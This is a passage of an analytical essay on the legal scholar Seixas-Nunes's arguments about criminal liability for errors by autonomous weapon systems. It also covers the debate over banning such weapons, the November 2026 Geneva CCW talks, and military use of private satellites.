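In *Nação e Defesa*, Seixas-Nunes writes that the Lubanga trial and appeals chambers "later embraced" the 2007 ruling, and a few lines later he says nearly the same of the Bemba decision. For both claims he cites the same two paragraphs of the appeal judgment, one of which sets the standard of virtual certainty. Only the claim about Bemba is correct. The possibility he describes on the blog existed for a time, but the trial judges had ruled it out more than ten years before his post.

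His proposal survives the mistake. If the court already accepted *dolus eventualis*, there would be little need to amend the Statute.

Courts still decide cases on the strict standard. In July 2025 the court convicted Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, a militia leader from the Central African Republic, of other crimes but not of rape. According to Minguet (2025), in *The ICC's Handling of Sexual Violence in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona Case*, the judges accepted that sexual violence had occurred, but found that Ngaïssona had not been virtually certain that it would. Minguet considers the reasoning weak. A programmer far from the battlefield could likewise argue that they were not virtually certain their weapon would commit a crime.

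Some scholars read Article 30 more broadly. Badar quotes the German criminal lawyer Kai Ambos, who thinks it may include versions of *dolus eventualis* that require awareness or certainty of the consequence. Such versions would hardly help convict a programmer who foresaw the consequence only as a possibility.

### Objections

Seixas-Nunes's distinction between error and accident is hard to maintain. He calls neural networks "unpredictable by definition", so everyone who builds or deploys one knows that it may misread something. If that knowledge is enough for *dolus eventualis*, every error is a risk that somebody foresaw and accepted, and no errors are left in his blameless category. The 2007 Lubanga ruling provides a possible reply. Its test concerned the risk of a crime and required express acceptance where that risk was low. A general awareness that machines fail would then not be enough,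 but a test report showing that the weapon misreads farm lorries might be. This preserves the distinction, but it also benefits programmers who run fewer tests and so learn of fewer specific risks.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, would limit criminal liability to wilful acts. In *War torts* (2016), she expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and holds that nobody can or should be criminally liable in such cases. She and Seixas-Nunes agree about errors. They may also agree about the programmer who knew of the one lorry in fifty, because she counts recklessness as wilful. They disagree about the programmer who forgot the check, whom he would also like to hold accountable. She also notes that most national legal systems, like international law, require wilfulness for war crimes. Article 30 binds only the ICC, so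 a national court that accepts recklessness could try a programmer without any amendment.

Other critics, including McDougall (2019) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, question the claim that unlawful killings by AWS would often leave nobody accountable. McDougall also thinks the debate has taken up the issues in the wrong order.

Marta Bo, an international criminal lawyer, rejects the idea that a machine errs by itself. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), she replies to Kevin Jon Heller, a keynote speaker at Seixas-Nunes's 2023 symposium. She argues that targeting mistakes come from a whole system of people and machines, and disputes that they must always leave gaps in accountability. On this view, errors trace back to people, including those who chose the training images and those who set the confidence level the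 network had to reach before firing. This contradicts Seixas-Nunes's claim that an error has no link with human behaviour. It does not make the programmer guilty, however, since a prosecutor would still have to prove the state of mind that the crime requires.

### Recording the facts behind each attack

A court can decide who is responsible only if it can find out what happened. A burnt-out lorry looks the same whether the cause was a jammed fin, a missing check or a misread load of pipes. Seixas-Nunes therefore wants programmers to build in "factual algorithms", which would report the factors behind the system's choice of action. He considers them the only way for a court to establish with certainty who or what caused a violation.

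In the valley, such a record might show that the camera data indicated a long vehicle with tubes, that no heat reading confirmed it, and that the drone fired anyway. Investigators could then look for the missing check in the code. A weapon could feasibly record its sensor data and outputs, much as a flight recorder does on an aircraft. Recording why the network mistook pipes for launch tubes is harder. In *Nação e Defesa*, Seixas-Nunes cites the Pentagon's research on explainable artificial intelligence, but also the philosopher Daniel Innerarity, who warns that machine learning can make deductive explanations impossible. In the book, he leaves the method as "the next challenge".

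The deploying state would also hold the record, and it is liable for an error and has the most to gain from calling it something else or saying nothing. Seixas-Nunes's proposal would therefore need a rule requiring states to preserve these records and hand them over to investigators.

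## Public positions on a ban, AI in current wars and private companies

Seixas-Nunes told Meyerhoff in April 2026 that people get scared of artificial intelligence because they do not understand it, so he tries to explain it to general audiences. He had earlier also given Saint Louis University a political reason, saying that states feel free to act as they want because citizens do not question their governments, and that "only when society is well informed can we change policies".

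Since 2023 he has given his views mostly in interviews, and he seems to have published little beyond "Scapegoats!" and the symposium foreword. In the second month of the war in Ukraine he discussed international criminal law in *Episode 40* of a Saint Louis University podcast. In April 2024 he spent an hour on Brain in a Vat, a philosophy podcast. According to Metacast's *Ethical Quandaries of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), he and the hosts discussed a thought experiment in which two states are at war and autonomous drones target terrorists without human intervention. They also discussed machine errors that lead to war crimes, misuse by armed groups and automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer without checking it. Meyerhoff's profile is the fullest account of his recent views, though much of it is paraphrase.

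### Four risks and one advantage

Seixas-Nunes first argues that people learn to trust tools that work well, such as satellite navigation, and come to accept whatever a machine tells them. Requiring a soldier to approve every strike therefore provides little real control if the soldier approves whatever appears on the screen.

He also repeats his book's warning that neural networks are unpredictable. In Meyerhoff's paraphrase, a simple algorithm follows a command, whereas a neural network combines the command with data from its surroundings. This distinction is loose, since a ship's anti-missile gun also reacts to its surroundings. Unpredictability is a good reason to demand tests, but it does not prove that a weapon will perform badly, because an unpredictable network may still make fewer mistakes than a soldier.

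He says that algorithms optimise and do not decide. The computer picks the most probable answer. Suppose the drone in the valley rates a shape as 70 per cent likely to be a rocket launcher and 30 per cent likely to be a farm lorry. The computer will pick "launcher", but the probabilities don't determine whether a 30 per cent chance of killing a farmer is acceptable. Programmers could require 95 per cent before the drone fires, but then they would have made that judgement in advance, for every case.

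The last risk is that AI obscures the chain of command. He asks whether the commander, the operator, the designer or the programmer is to blame if a weapon hits a school full of children. His book has an answer for each kind of failure, so the main difficulty here is the practical task of tracing what happened.

Despite these risks, he sees one large advantage. An army that can find one person walking down a street does not need to bomb the whole building or district, so it may kill fewer bystanders. He points out that the data for such a strike "comes from us". A supermarket loyalty card reveals an address, phone number, spending habits and location. Combined with satellites and other surveillance, such information lets a system predict where someone will be and even what they will be wearing.

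However, the advantage depends on choosing the right person. A precise missile lands where the army aimed it, whether or not the target is a combatant. Governments may also order more strikes if each one kills fewer civilians. In August 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, gave a related warning against weapons that "make it easier to wage war", quoted in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026).

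### What armies already use

In 2022 Seixas-Nunes called autonomous weapons a reality in one article but wrote in a blog post that they did not yet exist. By April 2026 he was saying that armies in current wars already use AI to identify targets and recommend weapons and timing, and he gave the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian leaders as an example.

This does not settle which of his 2022 statements was right. Software that recommends a target to an officer is not an AWS by his definition, because a person orders the attack. The dangers of misplaced trust and an unclear chain of command still apply.

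Reports from Ukraine describe weapons closer to his definition. *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), from the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in a fully autonomous attack. The account relies on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said AI identified the targets within a selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

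A manufacturer has reasons to make a product sound formidable, and his remark doesn't establish whether the drones adapted to new information, as Seixas-Nunes's definition requires. If the remark is accurate, only the person who selected the field could have protected a farmer in it. The institute also reports that a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia "last July".

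León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the institute, concludes from these cases that the human soldier who makes a deliberate choice is becoming an "obsolete legal fiction". He calls for new rules that would put enforceable obligations on states that deploy unpredictable weapons and make the companies that develop them liable. Seixas-Nunes also holds the deploying state responsible when a machine errs, but he thinks existing law already provides for this.

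### The case against a ban and the case for one

Seixas-Nunes sorts states into three groups. Some, including the Holy See, want a ban. A smaller group of the most powerful countries, including the United States, favours autonomous weapons, and the rest prefer to wait and see. He believes that these weapons will inevitably be used and that a ban is unrealistic, because countries that want the technology would disregard the law. Meyerhoff does not report him as saying that a ban would be wrong.

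Several arguments support the forecast. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states best able to build autonomous weapons have the most reason not to join. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) have left it since the invasion of Ukraine. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, by contrast, already apply to weapons in the field. If armies are going to use autonomous weapons anyway, a lawyer may save more lives by insisting on tests, records and trials than by seeking a ban.

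The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church and a party to the CCW, restated the opposite view in a paper for the convention's review conference in November 2026. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), it wants an immediate moratorium, followed by a binding treaty that would prohibit some systems and regulate the others. The treaty would prohibit weapons that target human beings and weapons "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", a phrase that Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes from the paper. A drone that destroys unmanned radars in a desert might remain lawful under the treaty, although the moratorium would stop its development for now.

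The Holy See's main argument is that applying distinction and proportionality takes moral virtues that only humans can exercise. Payne (2026) reports in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* that the Holy See sees machines as able only to calculate, while moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as persons. Seixas-Nunes asks roboticists to prove that their machines comply with the law, but no test result could answer the Holy See's objection.

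The paper also includes the practical argument that the algorithms of two enemies could interact in ways nobody foresaw and set off an uncontrollable escalation. That danger would remain even if each machine could perfectly tell soldiers from civilians.

Seixas-Nunes shares many of the Church's premises. He too says that an algorithm cannot be ethical, because ethics requires human understanding. Pope Leo XIV ruled out leaving the choice to kill to "opaque or automated processes" in his encyclical of May 2026, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026). That October, Silverman reports, the pope said that "machines are tools, not persons" and warned that legal personhood for AI could leave victims facing "a faceless entity". Seixas-Nunes makes a similar case against treating weapons as "quasi-agents", which also keeps responsibility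 with people.

He draws a different legal conclusion from it. If the duties belong to people, a commander can weigh the risk to civilians before launching the drone, and the drone itself needs no virtues. This works well for an hour-long flight over an empty desert but less well for a week-long flight over a town, because the commander cannot weigh the risk to people who have not yet arrived.

The claim that states would ignore a ban is also weaker than it looks. States break the Geneva Conventions too, but Seixas-Nunes does not conclude that the conventions are pointless. His proposed amendment to the Rome Statute would face much the same resistance. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted that ban. Blinding lasers were far less useful to armies than autonomy is, so the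 precedent is only limited evidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would work. But if a well-informed public can change policy, as he told Saint Louis University, it could also change how states respond to a ban.

Meyerhoff reports no comment from Seixas-Nunes on how his position differs from the Holy See's, and Seixas-Nunes does not appear to have addressed the difference publicly as a priest.

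### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Guterres asked the conference at its opening to start negotiating a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, as Observador's *Guterres pede ação da comunidade internacional contra armas letais autónomas* (2026) reports. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). About a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline.

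The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the Monday, and over the following days Russia and the United States weakened the text. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both phrases had been removed, reportedly because Russia objected to them. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Experts have two years to draw up the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers the result a failure. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

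The result fits Seixas-Nunes's view that powerful states do not want binding limits on this technology. It does not test his prediction that they would disregard a ban, because there is still no ban. But Russia's resistance to the word "negotiate" until the early hours counts against him. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Its resistance suggests that it expected a treaty to harm it, perhaps in reputation, even as an outsider.

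Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW, as others did with landmines. That route would avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but the resulting treaty would not include the countries that worry Seixas-Nunes most.

### Satellites and the "shift in sovereignty"

Companies own much of the technology that armies now depend on, an issue Seixas-Nunes addresses in his newer research on outer space. In the war in Ukraine, privately owned satellites provide military intelligence. He says these satellites have become legitimate military objectives and that this has "opened the door to a possible conflict in outer space".

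The reasoning follows from Article 52 of Additional Protocol I. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Ownership is not part of this test. A commercial satellite that photographs a tank column for an army contributes to military action through its use, even if it also photographs wheat fields for an insurer.

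Seixas-Nunes's statement, at least in Meyerhoff's paraphrase, is slightly too broad. Supplying an image once does not make a satellite a lawful target permanently, and an attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians. That harm could be large if the satellite also connects hospitals or ambulances.

The number of possible targets has grown quickly. Privacy International's *The new space race is already a war race* counts roughly 1,000 active satellites in 2014 and 10,000 in 2024, about 60 per cent of them operated by Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. It also finds that companies increasingly control the images and other data that satellites collect about the Earth, and supply them to governments under exclusive contracts.

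The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space. If an American company's satellite helped Ukrainian forces find targets, Russia might be entitled to attack the satellite, and the United States would remain responsible for the company's activities despite not being a party to the war. Seixas-Nunes does not appear to have published on outer space yet.

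He uses the phrase "shift in sovereignty" to mean that private companies are gaining influence in areas that governments once controlled, including weapons, data, infrastructure and access to advanced AI. The phrase makes more sense as a description of practical power than of law. An army that relies on a company's satellites or AI models may have to fight on the company's terms, but states keep their legal sovereignty because each company must still obey the country where it is based.

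This troubles him because a corporation lacks the social responsibility of a nation and acts "based on profit". Yet he finds it "very interesting" that some companies now limit how their products may be used, in effect telling states to be "more ethical than the states are". A company can drop such limits when its management or contracts change, whereas a treaty would bind a state until it formally withdrew.
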